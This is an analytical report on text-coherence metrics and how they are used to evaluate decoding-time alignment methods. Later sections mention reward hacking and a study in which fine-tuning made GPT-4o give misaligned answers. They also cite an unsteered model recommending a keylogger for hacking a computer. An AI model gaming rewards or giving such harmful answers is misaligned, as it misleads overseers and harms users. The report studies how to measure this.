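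### Diversity, MAUVE and QText

Researchers often report diversity alongside coherence to detect repetition. Diversity is usually the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct, as in the ARGS experiments. The text "Water the plant. Water the plant. Water the plant." has three distinct sequences of each length, so its diversity is 3/8 × 3/7 × 3/6 = 0.08. A string of random words can score 1, as can a text that makes the same point repeatedly in different words. Long responses tend to score lower than short ones because common phrases recur. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* counts only two-word sequences and pools them across all responses, so opening every response with the same phrase also lowers a policy's score.

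MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human-written ones. It is computed in four steps:

1. Convert every text into an embedding.
2. Sort the embeddings from both sets into clusters.
3. Record the share of each set that falls into each cluster. Call the generated shares P and the human shares Q.
4. For every mixture M = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1, plot the point with coordinates e^(−c × KL(P ‖ M)) and e^(−c × KL(Q ‖ M)), where c is a constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve.

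A MAUVE value near 1 means that the two sets of texts fill the clusters in similar proportions. If the embeddings cover only the continuations, swapping two continuations between prompts leaves MAUVE unchanged, even though neither fits its new prompt.

Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Decoded*, combined the three scores into one, which they call QText. They first rescale likelihood coherence using the lowest and highest values in the experiment:

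COH = (coherence − lowest + 1) / (highest − lowest + 1).

QText is then the harmonic mean:

QText = 3 / (1/diversity + 1/MAUVE + 1/COH).

QText is the harmonic mean of diversity, MAUVE and COH, so it stays low if any one of them is low. For example, if a repetitive method had a diversity of 0.06, a MAUVE of 0.10 and a COH of 1, the ordinary average would be 0.39, but QText would be 0.11.

Rescaling makes QText scores hard to compare between papers. If coherence ranges from −3.5 to −0.5 in one experiment, a text that scores −2.74 has a COH of 0.44. Adding a method that scores −6 raises the same text's COH to 0.66.

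COH also gives more predictable text higher scores, though such text isn't always better. The table shows averages from Garces Arias and colleagues over seven language models and three kinds of text. The last three scores are out of 100. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one. The contrastive-search row uses the maximum penalty for tokens that resemble the earlier text.

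| Source of text | Likelihood coherence | Diversity | MAUVE | QText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 50 | −0.55 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | −2.21 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 85.3 |
| Human writers | −2.74 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 87.4 |
| Contrastive search, maximum penalty, k = 50 | −5.76 | 88.0 | 11.3 | 10.9 |

Human writing falls between the repetitive text of beam search and the erratic text of extreme contrastive search. Its QText is below 100 mainly because its COH is about 0.73 (calculated from the other figures). It would be better to use likelihood to measure how far a text is from the value for human writing, in either direction.

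### How the formulas fail on short answers

Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" In this example, the TF-IDF weights are 3 for "capital", 4 for "Australia", 6 for "Sydney", 7 for the rarer "Canberra", and 0 for common words such as "the".

| Response | TF-IDF overlap | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 0 | undefined |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | 0.58 | 1 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | 0.64 | 1 |
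| The capital of Australia is the capital of Australia. | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The response that gives no information gets the maximum overlap score, and the one-word correct answer gets zero. The response with the wrong city scores higher than the one with the right city because the wrong city's name is more common, so it adds less weight for a word missing from the prompt. SimCSE would probably give "Canberra" more than zero, since its embeddings reflect meaning as well as exact words. But a response that rephrases the question would still score near 1, and the correct single word could score well below that. Adjacent-sentence similarity is undefined for all four responses because the formula divides by m − 1, which is zero when a response has only one sentence.

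Likelihood has a different weakness in that it can reward repetition. If each token in a sentence has a probability of 10% the first time the sentence appears, 80% the second time and 95% after that, the average log-probability per token is −2.30 for one copy, −0.86 for three and −0.29 for ten. The score improves with each copy even though the text gets worse. The score of a one-word answer depends on only one or two probabilities, so it can change a great deal if the user words the question differently.

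### Likelihood and human preferences

Su and Collier found this pattern in real text. They had GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, continue the openings of web pages, and scored the continuations with OPT-2.7B.

| Decoding method | Likelihood coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −0.46 | 4.0% |
| Greedy | −0.58 | 5.4% |
| Contrastive search | −1.52 | 92.5% |
| Top-k sampling | −2.35 | 91.3% |
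| Nucleus sampling | −2.88 | 93.6% |

Given the opening "Kobe Bryant is", beam search repeated one sentence about him until it reached the length limit. Greedy and beam search also scored highest when the scoring was done with a smaller OPT model (125 million parameters) or a much larger one (13 billion).

However, the coherence score matched readers' preferences among the three high-diversity methods. Five graders compared continuations of 200 openings, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness together. They preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling by 64.2% to 20.3%, and to top-k sampling by 68.7% to 16.6%. The nucleus-sampling continuation of "Kobe Bryant is" drifted to other players and then to American football, the kind of change in topic that a low coherence score should reveal.

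*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compares contrastive search with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a large model rates much more likely than a small one does. Four native speakers compared continuations of 150 news, Wikipedia and story prompts and chose the one more likely to be written by a human. They picked contrastive search 65.0% to 68.5% of the time, depending on the kind of text, and contrastive decoding 29.5% to 33.0%. MAUVE scores were higher for contrastive decoding on all three kinds of text, including news, where it scored 92.2 and contrastive search scored 84.1.

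Su and Xu conclude that the balance between coherence and diversity matches human preferences better than MAUVE does. They base this on plots and don't calculate a correlation, but it can be checked roughly against their tables. Their results and the earlier ones they cite include human judgements of three pairs of methods for each of the three kinds of text. The method people preferred has the higher likelihood coherence in all nine comparisons, the higher MAUVE score in six and the higher diversity in three. The comparisons aren't independent, and none includes greedy search, which has the highest coherence of all the methods but a diversity below 4%. The results therefore support using diversity to rule out repetitive methods and coherence to compare the rest.

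Garces Arias and colleagues tested a much wider range of texts. Five native English speakers each ranked 39 continuations of one prompt from each of three sources (news, Wikipedia and fiction) by how human-like, fluent and coherent they seemed. Likelihood coherence had a low but statistically significant positive correlation with the human scores, while the correlation for diversity was positive but very weak and not significant. QText had a stronger Pearson correlation of 0.64, which accounts for about 41% of the variation in human scores.

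Coherence and diversity could still be informative despite their low Pearson correlations with readers' ratings. A Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be weak if readers dislike both extremes. For the news prompt, two of the five lowest-rated continuations came from beam search, which tends to produce very high coherence, and the other three came from contrastive search with a strong penalty, which tends to produce very low coherence. The best-rated continuations came from moderate settings.

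The study is also limited by its use of only three prompts. The paper reports 570 evaluations, although five people ranking 39 texts for each prompt would give 585. MAUVE scores a whole set of texts, so the comparison with QText relies on a single continuation to represent everything that a model and decoding method produced, which probably adds noise.

### Similarity to the previous message

The evidence on embedding similarity comes from conversation. In *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019) used embeddings to measure how far a chatbot's reply was in meaning from the messages before it. Five native English speakers rated the replies in 150 Reddit dialogues and 150 dialogues from film and television subtitles. Replies closer in meaning to the earlier messages got higher ratings, but the correlations were 0.15 to 0.40 in size, depending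 on the dataset and the embedding model, so similarity accounted for at most 16% of the variation in ratings.

For every embedding model and both datasets, comparing the reply with the latest message alone gave a slightly stronger correlation than comparing it with the last two. The score therefore depends on how much of a long conversation the researcher treats as the prompt. SimCSE is newer than the three embedding models in this study and may do better, but these correlations don't justify using similarity in place of human readers.

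One reason for the weak correlation is that a reply can stay on topic and still make no sense. Dziri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that mentions its three cats, then says it has none when the user asks how many it has. They tried to detect such errors with a classifier that labels a reply as following from the conversation, contradicting it or doing neither. The best version matched the label derived from human ratings 55% of the time on Reddit and 50% on subtitles. The training data may partly explain these results, since many of its "contradictions" were just random words from the conversation.

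### Damaging good texts on purpose

To find out which errors each metric detects, Liu and colleagues took 500 human-written passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit and damaged them in nine ways. For four of these, a language model rewrote one to three sentences in each passage. It broke a transition, for example, by ending a sentence about a suicide with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. It created topic drift by changing a sentence praising physical education into one praising chess strategy. The other five used simple rules, such as reordering sentences or inserting some from another document.

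They also made a harmless version of each passage by paraphrasing the same number of sentences without changing the meaning. This control is essential because a metric might respond to any rewriting. For each metric, they measured how far a set of texts was from a human reference set and calculated

z = (distance − average distance between two human sets) / (standard deviation of that distance).

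A metric detects a kind of damage if z is reliably higher for the damaged texts than for the paraphrases. The table shows the results at the highest level of damage. MiniLM is a general-purpose sentence-embedding model, and CHORD is the new metric Liu and colleagues propose.

| Damage | Perplexity | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MiniLM embeddings | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause and effect | no | no | no | yes |
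| Contradiction | no | no | no | yes |
| Broken transition | no | no | yes | yes |
| Topic drift | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reordered sentences | yes | no | no | yes |
| Shuffled words | yes | no | no | yes |
| Repeated sentences | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inserted machine-written sentences | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentences from other documents | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE responded about as strongly to harmless paraphrases (z = 27.3) as to contradictions (z = 27.6), so its high z for contradictions doesn't show that it detects them specifically. Perplexity hardly responded to either (z = 1.1 for contradictions and 1.4 for paraphrases). A contradiction can use ordinary words in a fluent sentence, so the text stays about as predictable as before. Likelihood coherence is closely related to perplexity and probably misses contradictions too.

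CHORD is a distance between two sets of texts, like MAUVE, but it represents the texts differently. Liu and colleagues insert each passage into a prompt that asks for a one-word summary with its coherence and order of ideas in mind. They don't use the word that the model, Qwen3.5-27B, would write. Instead they take the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, a list of 5,120 numbers. For generated texts g and human reference texts r,

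CHORD = mean of k(g, g′) + mean of k(r, r′) − 2 × mean of k(g, r),

where k(a, b) = e^(−|a − b|² / (2σ²)) is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ is the typical distance between human texts. CHORD is near 0 when generated texts are as similar to the human ones as each set is to itself.

The representation mattered far more than the distance formula. GPT-2's internal states with CHORD's formula detected only three of the nine kinds of damage, while CHORD's representation with MAUVE's clustering detected all nine. Since a Qwen model had also written the edits, CHORD might have been recognising a related model's style, so Liu and colleagues repeated the edits with a Mistral model. CHORD detected 11 of the 12 combinations of error and severity at all levels of damage when Mistral wrote the edits, and 10 of 12 when Qwen did.

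Reversed causes were the hardest errors to detect. However, the paper's example changes "opt out" to "opt in", which reverses the sentence's meaning but doesn't involve a cause, so some of these edits may not have made the passage incoherent.

Both language-model judges, using the same Qwen model, also detected all nine kinds. CHORD's z for contradictions was higher than the direct judge's (84.3 against 16.2), but CHORD also responded more to harmless paraphrasing (6.0 against 0.3). The test therefore doesn't show that CHORD distinguishes incoherence from harmless paraphrasing better than a judge does.

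### How CHORD compares with human readers

Liu and colleagues then used 3,240 human comparisons from the original MAUVE study, which covered eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. They ranked the eight by how often readers said the text made sense, and checked each metric against that ranking. The table lists MAUVE with two different embedding models. Fréchet-BERT Distance compares the average and spread of two sets of embeddings. The last column gives the number of pairs of settings that each metric orders as the readers did. Liu and colleagues report CHORD's count of 27, and the other counts are calculated from their rank correlations.

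| Metric | Kinds of damage detected, of 9 | Spearman correlation with readers | Pairs in the human order, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 9 | 0.98 | 27 |
| Fréchet-BERT Distance | 4 | 0.93 | 26 |
| MAUVE with ELECTRA | 5 | 0.93 | 25 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 5 | 0.90 | 25 |
| Perplexity, distance from human value | 5 | 0.88 | 24 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | 3 | −0.19 | 14 |

CHORD ranks first, but by only one pair, over a metric that failed to detect five kinds of damage. Ranking GPT-2 settings apparently doesn't require detecting subtle contradictions, probably because the settings' faults are more obvious. Perplexity also does well when scored by distance from human text, though the eight settings don't include greedy or beam search. The original MAUVE study used longer texts and larger samples and found a strong correlation with readers' judgments, so the negative result for MAUVE with GPT-2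 applies to the short texts used here.

A second test gave clearer support for CHORD. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of human and machine texts without knowing which was which, and agreed on 82%. They preferred the human text to GPT-2's in 47.5% of judgments and GPT-2's in 32.5%. Against four models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right, they preferred the human text in 88.8% of judgments and the machine text in 8.8%. CHORD rated GPT-2 closer to human writing than all four of these models, while MAUVE rated two of them closer than GPT-2. Each model appeared in only ten pairs, so the test supports the ranking of the two groups but not of the models within them.

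### Which measures suit a chatbot's responses

Most of this evidence concerns models that continue a story or an article. A good continuation keeps to the subject and style of its opening, so similarity and predictability are reasonable signs of quality. A good response to an instruction may look nothing like the prompt. It may be a number, a table, a translation or a piece of code, and a refusal that repeats the request can be closer to the prompt than a helpful answer. None of these studies compared a coherence metric with human readers on responses to instructions, and Garces Arias and colleagues say explicitly that they didn't test fine-tuned models. These uses are reasonable in light of how the measures work:

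| Measure | Suitable use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt similarity | Finding long responses that may have left the subject, for a person to check | Rewards repeating the request |
| Likelihood coherence | Finding gibberish or loops, by distance from good responses to the same prompts | Treats the most predictable text as best |
| Adjacent-sentence similarity | Finding abrupt changes of subject in long prose | Penalises lists and can't score one sentence |
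| TF-IDF overlap | Finding responses that copy the prompt | Ignores synonyms and meaning |
| Judge's rating | Checking for contradictions and whether the response fits the request | Depends on the judge and its instructions |
| HelpSteer-style rating | Comparing the clarity of individual responses | May miss faults that are rare in its training data |
| Diversity | Finding repeated wording in responses of similar length | Gives random words full marks |
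| CHORD | Comparing large sets of responses with human-written ones | Needs a matching reference set and can't assess a single response |

Even a judge's rating is hard to interpret without a reference score. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the direct judge gave human-written web text an average of only 3.96 out of 10, probably because the researchers had packed the text into fixed-length blocks, which can run one document into the next. GPT-2-large averaged 2.02 in the same format, so the comparison is still informative despite the low human score.

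CHORD has a further problem with chatbot responses, because its representation contains information about things other than coherence. Liu and colleagues made two versions of a set of 1,000 safe chatbot responses, replacing some responses with unsafe ones in the first version and the same responses with safe answers to the same prompts in the second. With its usual coherence prompt, CHORD could distinguish the two versions when only 5% of the responses had been replaced. Training a policy to be harmless could therefore change its CHORD score even if the coherence of its responses stayed the same.

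## What coherence scores add to reward and win rate

Papers on decoding-time alignment often report a coherence score alongside the average reward to show that steering hasn't damaged the text. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues' reward-shaping method raised the average reward of Llama3-8B-Instruct from −0.24 to 2.04, while coherence went from 0.60 to 0.61. They count the steady coherence as a success, but the score may have barely moved because it isn't sensitive to the changes that matter.

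### Preserved quality or an insensitive score

Wang and colleagues measure coherence as the SimCSE similarity between prompt and response. In their main results, every policy scores between 0.60 and 0.67. The prompts affect the score more than the steering does. Without steering, the same Llama model scores 0.60 on HH-RLHF and 0.66 on the Reddit questions in SHP.

GPT-4's verdicts vary much more than coherence scores. Wang and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives in six setups, for a total of 18 comparisons. In 13 of them, the two methods have the same coherence to two decimal places, yet the win-tie rate ranges from 59.3% to 76.0%. Reward gaps don't reliably predict the verdicts either. In the Llama experiment on HH-RLHF, reward leads of 0.17, 0.20 and 1.67 points all came with a win-tie rate of 59.3%.

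In one case, coherence scores seem to have shown a difference that reward scores did not. On the Reddit questions, controlled decoding had an average reward of 3.10 with ordinary rewards and 3.09 with min-max scaled ones, but scaling lowered coherence from 0.65 to 0.61 and diversity from 0.77 to 0.69. GPT-4's judgments seem to reflect this difference too, since the new method won or tied 64% of its comparisons with the ordinary version and 76% with the scaled one. But the new method also won or tied 76% against the scaled version on HH-RLHF, where scaling had not lowered coherence or diversity.

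There was also little damage for coherence scores to detect in these experiments, because Wang and colleagues had picked a reward strength at which neither reward hacking nor over-steering had set in. A better test would measure coherence at the stronger settings, where average reward rose but GPT-4 preferred the unsteered responses. The paper reports reward and win-tie rates for those settings, but not coherence. If coherence had stayed near 0.61 there, we would know that it misses this kind of damage.

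Another test is to score responses that are known to be bad, such as loops, random words or answers to a different prompt. If these also scored about 0.6, the steady score in the main results would not be evidence that the responses stayed coherent.

### An alarm for broken text

Kanai and colleagues ran something close to that test by accident, because several of the methods they compared with AISP broke down. They report average reward, diversity and SimCSE coherence for five methods in twelve setups. RE-Control, one of the five, trains a small network to push the language model's internal state towards higher rewards. These are some of the results:

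| Policy and prompts | Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | Best-of-N | −1.78 | 0.882 | 0.658 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | ARGS | −11.97 | 0.774 | 0.066 |
| Gemma3-4B, SHP | Best-of-N | −3.43 | 0.879 | 0.646 |
| Gemma3-4B, SHP | ARGS | −7.08 | 0.910 | 0.192 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Best-of-N | −3.71 | 0.874 | 0.629 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | RE-Control | −10.24 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
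| Llama3-8B, SHP | Best-of-N | −2.38 | 0.693 | 0.623 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | RE-Control | −9.28 | 0.836 | 0.559 |

Coherence scores can fall a long way. Of the 60 results, 11 have a coherence below 0.3, while AISP and best-of-N always score above 0.6. The steady 0.60 to 0.61 in Wang and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence that steering didn't wreck most of the responses, but not that the responses were equally good.

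Low coherence is a better warning sign of poor responses than low diversity. In 8 of the 11 low-coherence results, diversity is above 0.7, and with Gemma3-4B the ARGS responses have the highest diversity of any method. Such text doesn't repeat itself, but it has little to do with the prompt. The other three results also have low diversity, which suggests repetitive loops.

The average reward would also have revealed the problem in all 11 cases, since it is at least 3.6 points below that of best-of-N in each. Coherence mainly helps to explain a low reward. In the last row of the table, RE-Control has a very low reward, but its coherence is only slightly below normal and its diversity is high. The responses seem related to the prompts, so the cause is probably something other than broken text. Coherence is also easier to interpret on its own, because a reward score's zero is arbitrary.

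A coherence check would be most useful when choosing settings. Kanai and colleagues chose the reward weight for ARGS by its average reward on ten training prompts. They tried weights as low as 0.00001, at which ARGS is practically the same as ordinary decoding, so their options included a safe one. Checking coherence on a somewhat larger set of prompts might have ruled out the weights that produced broken text.

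An average coherence score, like an average reward, can hide a minority of broken responses. If 90% of responses score 0.67 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.61, the same as if every response scored 0.61. Researchers who want to use coherence to detect broken responses should also report the share that score below some low value, such as 0.2. They should read a sample of those responses, because a correct one-word answer can also score low.

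### Whether the measures rank working methods alike

Excluding the broken methods, the method with the highest reward is often not the most coherent. AISP adds random noise to the model's internal state just before the model picks each token, and over many rounds shifts the noise towards values that led to high rewards. It has a higher average reward than best-of-N in all twelve setups, but lower coherence in eight, including all six on HH-RLHF. Its diversity is higher than best-of-N's in eight setups.

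Kanai and colleagues suggest that AISP doesn't always score highest on diversity and coherence because reward models may not prioritise them. This is plausible, since reward models aren't trained to score similarity to the prompt. The differences are also small, at most 0.029 for coherence.

GPT-4's verdicts give some support to coherence as a measure of preference alignment. Across the twelve setups, AISP's lead over best-of-N in GPT-4's verdicts tends to be larger where its lead in coherence is larger (Spearman correlation 0.56). However, the correlation is 0.77 for the six SHP setups and −0.49 for the six HH-RLHF setups. With so few setups and only 100 prompts in each comparison, we can't tell whether the relationship is real.

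Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, compare more methods. Their own method, CARDS, writes a response in short segments and ends each one where the language model becomes unsure of the next token. If a segment's reward is too low, CARDS usually discards it and draws another. They tested nine methods on HH-RLHF prompts with each of two base models, and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 10. Here are five of the results for Llama-7B, with length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2:

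| Method | Average reward | GPT-4 score | Coherence | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.80 | 5.26 | 0.872 | 0.77% |
| PPO | 6.10 | 5.76 | 0.871 | 0.49% |
| DPO | 6.01 | 5.52 | 0.873 | 0.40% |
| ARGS | 7.85 | 5.82 | 0.831 | 0.54% |
| CARDS | 8.30 | 6.28 | 0.856 | 1.61% |

DPO has the highest coherence of all nine methods, but the lowest diversity (0.499), the lowest length-controlled win rate and the second-lowest GPT-4 score. The win rates are all so low that the gaps between them are weak evidence, but DPO's GPT-4 score is consistent with its low win rate.

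Across all nine methods, the Spearman correlation between average reward and GPT-4 score is 0.88 for both base models. The correlation between coherence and GPT-4 score is −0.44 for Llama-7B and 0.38 for Mistral-7B, and neither is clearly different from zero. Reward tracked GPT-4 score much more closely than coherence did here, even though the reward model that produced the reward scores had also steered several of the methods.

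Li and colleagues conclude that CARDS improves the "general utility" of responses, by which they mean diversity, coherence and AlpacaEval results. But it improves coherence only with Mistral-7B, where its score of 0.874 is the highest. With Llama-7B, it scores below the unsteered model. Li and colleagues say they measure coherence as Khanov and colleagues do, but their scores of 0.83 to 0.87 are far above the 0.47 to 0.55 in the ARGS experiments. Some detail of the calculation probably differs, so coherence scores from different papers, like rewards from different reward models, can't be compared directly.

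*Adaptive Blockwise Search* measures coherence by the similarity between adjacent sentences, which ignores the prompt. Its method writes a response in blocks, drawing several candidates for each block and keeping the one with the highest reward. The best version draws more candidates for early blocks than for later ones. The table gives this version's results with DeepSeek-7B on prompts that test harmlessness, positive film reviews and school mathematics. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

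| Task | Method | Average reward | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | No steering | 0.18 | 37.83 | 0.35 |
| Harmlessness | Best-of-N | 0.21 | 34.80 | 0.41 |
| Harmlessness | Blockwise search | 0.23 | 10.65 | 0.32 |
| Film reviews | No steering | 0.44 | 16.59 | 0.35 |
| Film reviews | Best-of-N | 0.97 | 12.13 | 0.36 |
| Film reviews | Blockwise search | 0.99 | 12.03 | 0.38 |
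| Mathematics | No steering | 0.11 | 12.94 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Best-of-N | 0.31 | 11.77 | 0.34 |
| Mathematics | Blockwise search | 0.31 | 10.12 | 0.40 |

For film reviews, the methods rank in the same order by reward and by coherence. For harmlessness, blockwise search has the highest reward but the lowest coherence, although its text is by far the most fluent as measured by perplexity. For mathematics, the unsteered model has by far the highest coherence but the lowest reward. Similarity between adjacent sentences may be an unsuitable measure of coherence for mathematics, because each step of a solution should add something new.

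Blockwise search also has a higher win rate against the unsteered model than best-of-N does on all three tasks. The win rates may not be independent evidence, because the paper's formula counts the response with the higher reward as the winner, although the text also names GPT-4.1 as an evaluator.

All the measures agree in *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025). Its method combines two fine-tuned language models and, at each token, uses whichever is expected to lead to the higher reward for the finished response. The method has the highest average reward in every setup, and the highest SimCSE coherence and diversity in the three setups where the paper reports them. With GPT-4 as judge, its win-tie rates range from 50% to 73.75%. The 50% was against best-of-N, so the method at best matched best-of-N in that setup.

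### A weak check on reward hacking

Coherence scores could reveal reward hacking that makes responses incoherent, because those responses would have a high reward but a low coherence score. None of Kanai and colleagues' 60 results shows this pattern. Whenever coherence collapsed, the reward collapsed too, so this kind of reward hacking evidently did not occur.

The harder cases are fluent responses that stay on the subject. In the basil example at the start of this report, the padded response lost some coherence because it strayed into Italian cooking. It would have lost less if the padding had been only about yellow leaves.

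Wrong answers can also be coherent. Chakraborty and colleagues print several responses to a puzzle: if 1.5 chickens lay 1.5 eggs in 1.5 days, how many eggs do nine chickens lay in nine days? One language model's response says each chicken lays one egg a day and gives the answer as 81. The combined method's response says each lays two thirds of an egg a day and gives the correct answer, 54. Both explanations are clear and reuse the words of the question, so similarity to the prompt gives little reason to prefer the right one.

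Harmful answers can also be coherent. In an example from *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, a user asks for the best way to hack someone's personal computer. The unsteered model repeats the question and then recommends a keylogger, which records what people type. The steered model advises against hacking and suggests talking to the person about security. Both answers stay on the subject. Li and colleagues found that attempts to get harmful responses from the unsteered Llama-7B succeeded every time on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, yet its coherence on HH-RLHF was among the highest they measured.

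Wang and colleagues seem to accept this limit. They used GPT-4 as a judge to monitor reward hacking and to assess qualities that diversity, coherence and average reward don't capture.

### A filter for separating broken from misaligned responses

Research on misaligned models uses coherence scores differently, to filter out incoherent answers before counting misaligned ones. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and then asked it unrelated open-ended questions. A language-model judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. The researchers discarded answers with a coherence score below 50 and counted the rest as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30.

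A judge may give a garbled answer a low alignment score even if the answer expresses no harmful aim. Without the coherence filter, a fine-tuning method that only damages a model could therefore appear to make it malicious. The judge's coherence rating works better as a filter than similarity to the prompt, which would also remove short answers and answers that deliberately change the subject.

The cut-off can have a large effect on the result. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers, with these invented numbers:

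| Coherence rating | Model A: answers | Model A: misaligned | Model B: answers | Model B: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 600 | 30 | 900 | 63 |
| 50 to 89 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Below 50 | 200 | 80 | 50 | 5 |

If we keep every answer, model A is misaligned 16% of the time and model B 7.8%. With a coherence cut-off of 50, the rates are 10% and 7.7%. With a cut-off of 90, they are 5% and 7%, so model B looks worse. If we apply the cut-off of 50 but divide by all 1,000 answers rather than only the ones we kept, the rates are 8% and 7.3%.

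A strict cut-off shows how often a model is misaligned when its answers are clearly coherent, but it can remove answers that are clumsy and still harmful. A lenient one includes more noise, so none of these rates is the correct one. Researchers can show how the choice affects the result by reporting the rate at several cut-offs, along with the share of answers each one removes. In the example, a cut-off of 50 removes 20% of model A's answers and 5% of model B's, which is an important difference between the models.

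The same filter could help in alignment papers. A judge could compare two policies on all prompts, then on only those where both responses are coherent. If the steered policy lost the first comparison but won the second, its main problem would be occasional incoherence, and a lower reward strength might fix it. If it lost both, even its coherent responses would be worse. The filtered result can't replace the full one, because users receive the incoherent responses too.

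### Composite scores and trade-off curves

QText, from the previous section, combines diversity, MAUVE and coherence into one score. Combining reward with coherence is harder, because there is no natural way to decide how large a change in similarity should count as much as one point of reward.

Kanai and colleagues don't compute a composite, but their results for Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF, with UltraRM as the reward model, show how one can go wrong. Suppose we rescale each column so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then weight reward at 60% and coherence at 40%. The last column repeats the calculation without the two methods with the lowest rewards.

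| Method | Average reward | Coherence | Composite, five methods | Composite, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, nucleus sampling | −2.62 | 0.637 | 0.985 | 0.400 |
| Best-of-N, random noise | −2.60 | 0.633 | 0.937 | 0.356 |
| AISP | −2.45 | 0.623 | 0.825 | 0.600 |
| RE-Control | −7.54 | 0.619 | 0.327 | – |
| ARGS | −9.27 | 0.605 | 0.000 | – |

AISP has the third-highest composite score among all five methods. When we drop the two weakest, ARGS and RE-Control, it comes first, even though the responses and weights are unchanged. Those two methods have such low rewards that including them stretches the reward scale, so AISP's 0.17-point lead over best-of-N adds very little to its composite score. With all five methods, reward would need a weight of about 95% for AISP to come first. Both composites show a clear winner, but GPT-4 preferred AISP and best-of-N with nucleus sampling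 equally often, on 41% of prompts each.

A composite also hides the reason for a low score. ARGS has a composite of zero and the lowest coherence in the table, but its coherence of 0.605 is normal for a working policy. A reader who saw only the composite wouldn't know that the problem is its reward.

The same difficulty arises when a composite does the steering. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* proposes guiding a film critique with

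R = λ × (helpfulness and harmlessness reward) + (1 − λ) × (critique reward),

where λ sets the balance. A λ of 0.5 looks like equal weighting, but it is equal only if the two rewards vary by similar amounts. If one differs by 4 points between typical candidates and the other by 0.2, the first will decide almost every choice.

A trade-off curve shows reward and coherence as separate measures. To draw one, a researcher runs a method at several settings and plots a point for each, with reward on one axis and coherence on the other. If one method has higher coherence than another at every level of reward, it is better on both measures. If the curves cross, the choice of method depends on how much coherence someone is willing to give up for reward.

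In results from Kanai and colleagues, three settings of AISP had average rewards between −2.15 and −2.12, but their KL divergences from the base model were 140.9, 90.6 and 19.3. The settings look the same by average reward alone, but KL divergence makes the last one the obvious choice, since it gets about as much reward while staying far closer to the base model.

Wang and colleagues plot reward, diversity and coherence as they raise the maximum reward that their method can assign. Reward rises, and they find no loss of diversity or coherence. This supports their choice of settings, but the coherence score could stay flat despite a decline that only a judge would notice. Their plots put reward and coherence on separate vertical axes, so how steep or flat each line looks depends partly on the range chosen for its axis.

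Coherence is a weak indicator of quality once a policy is working, so it makes more sense to set a minimum coherence score than to give coherence a weight. A researcher could discard any setting whose coherence falls well below the base model's and let a judge choose among the rest. A minimum of 0.60 would exclude none of the five methods in the table above.
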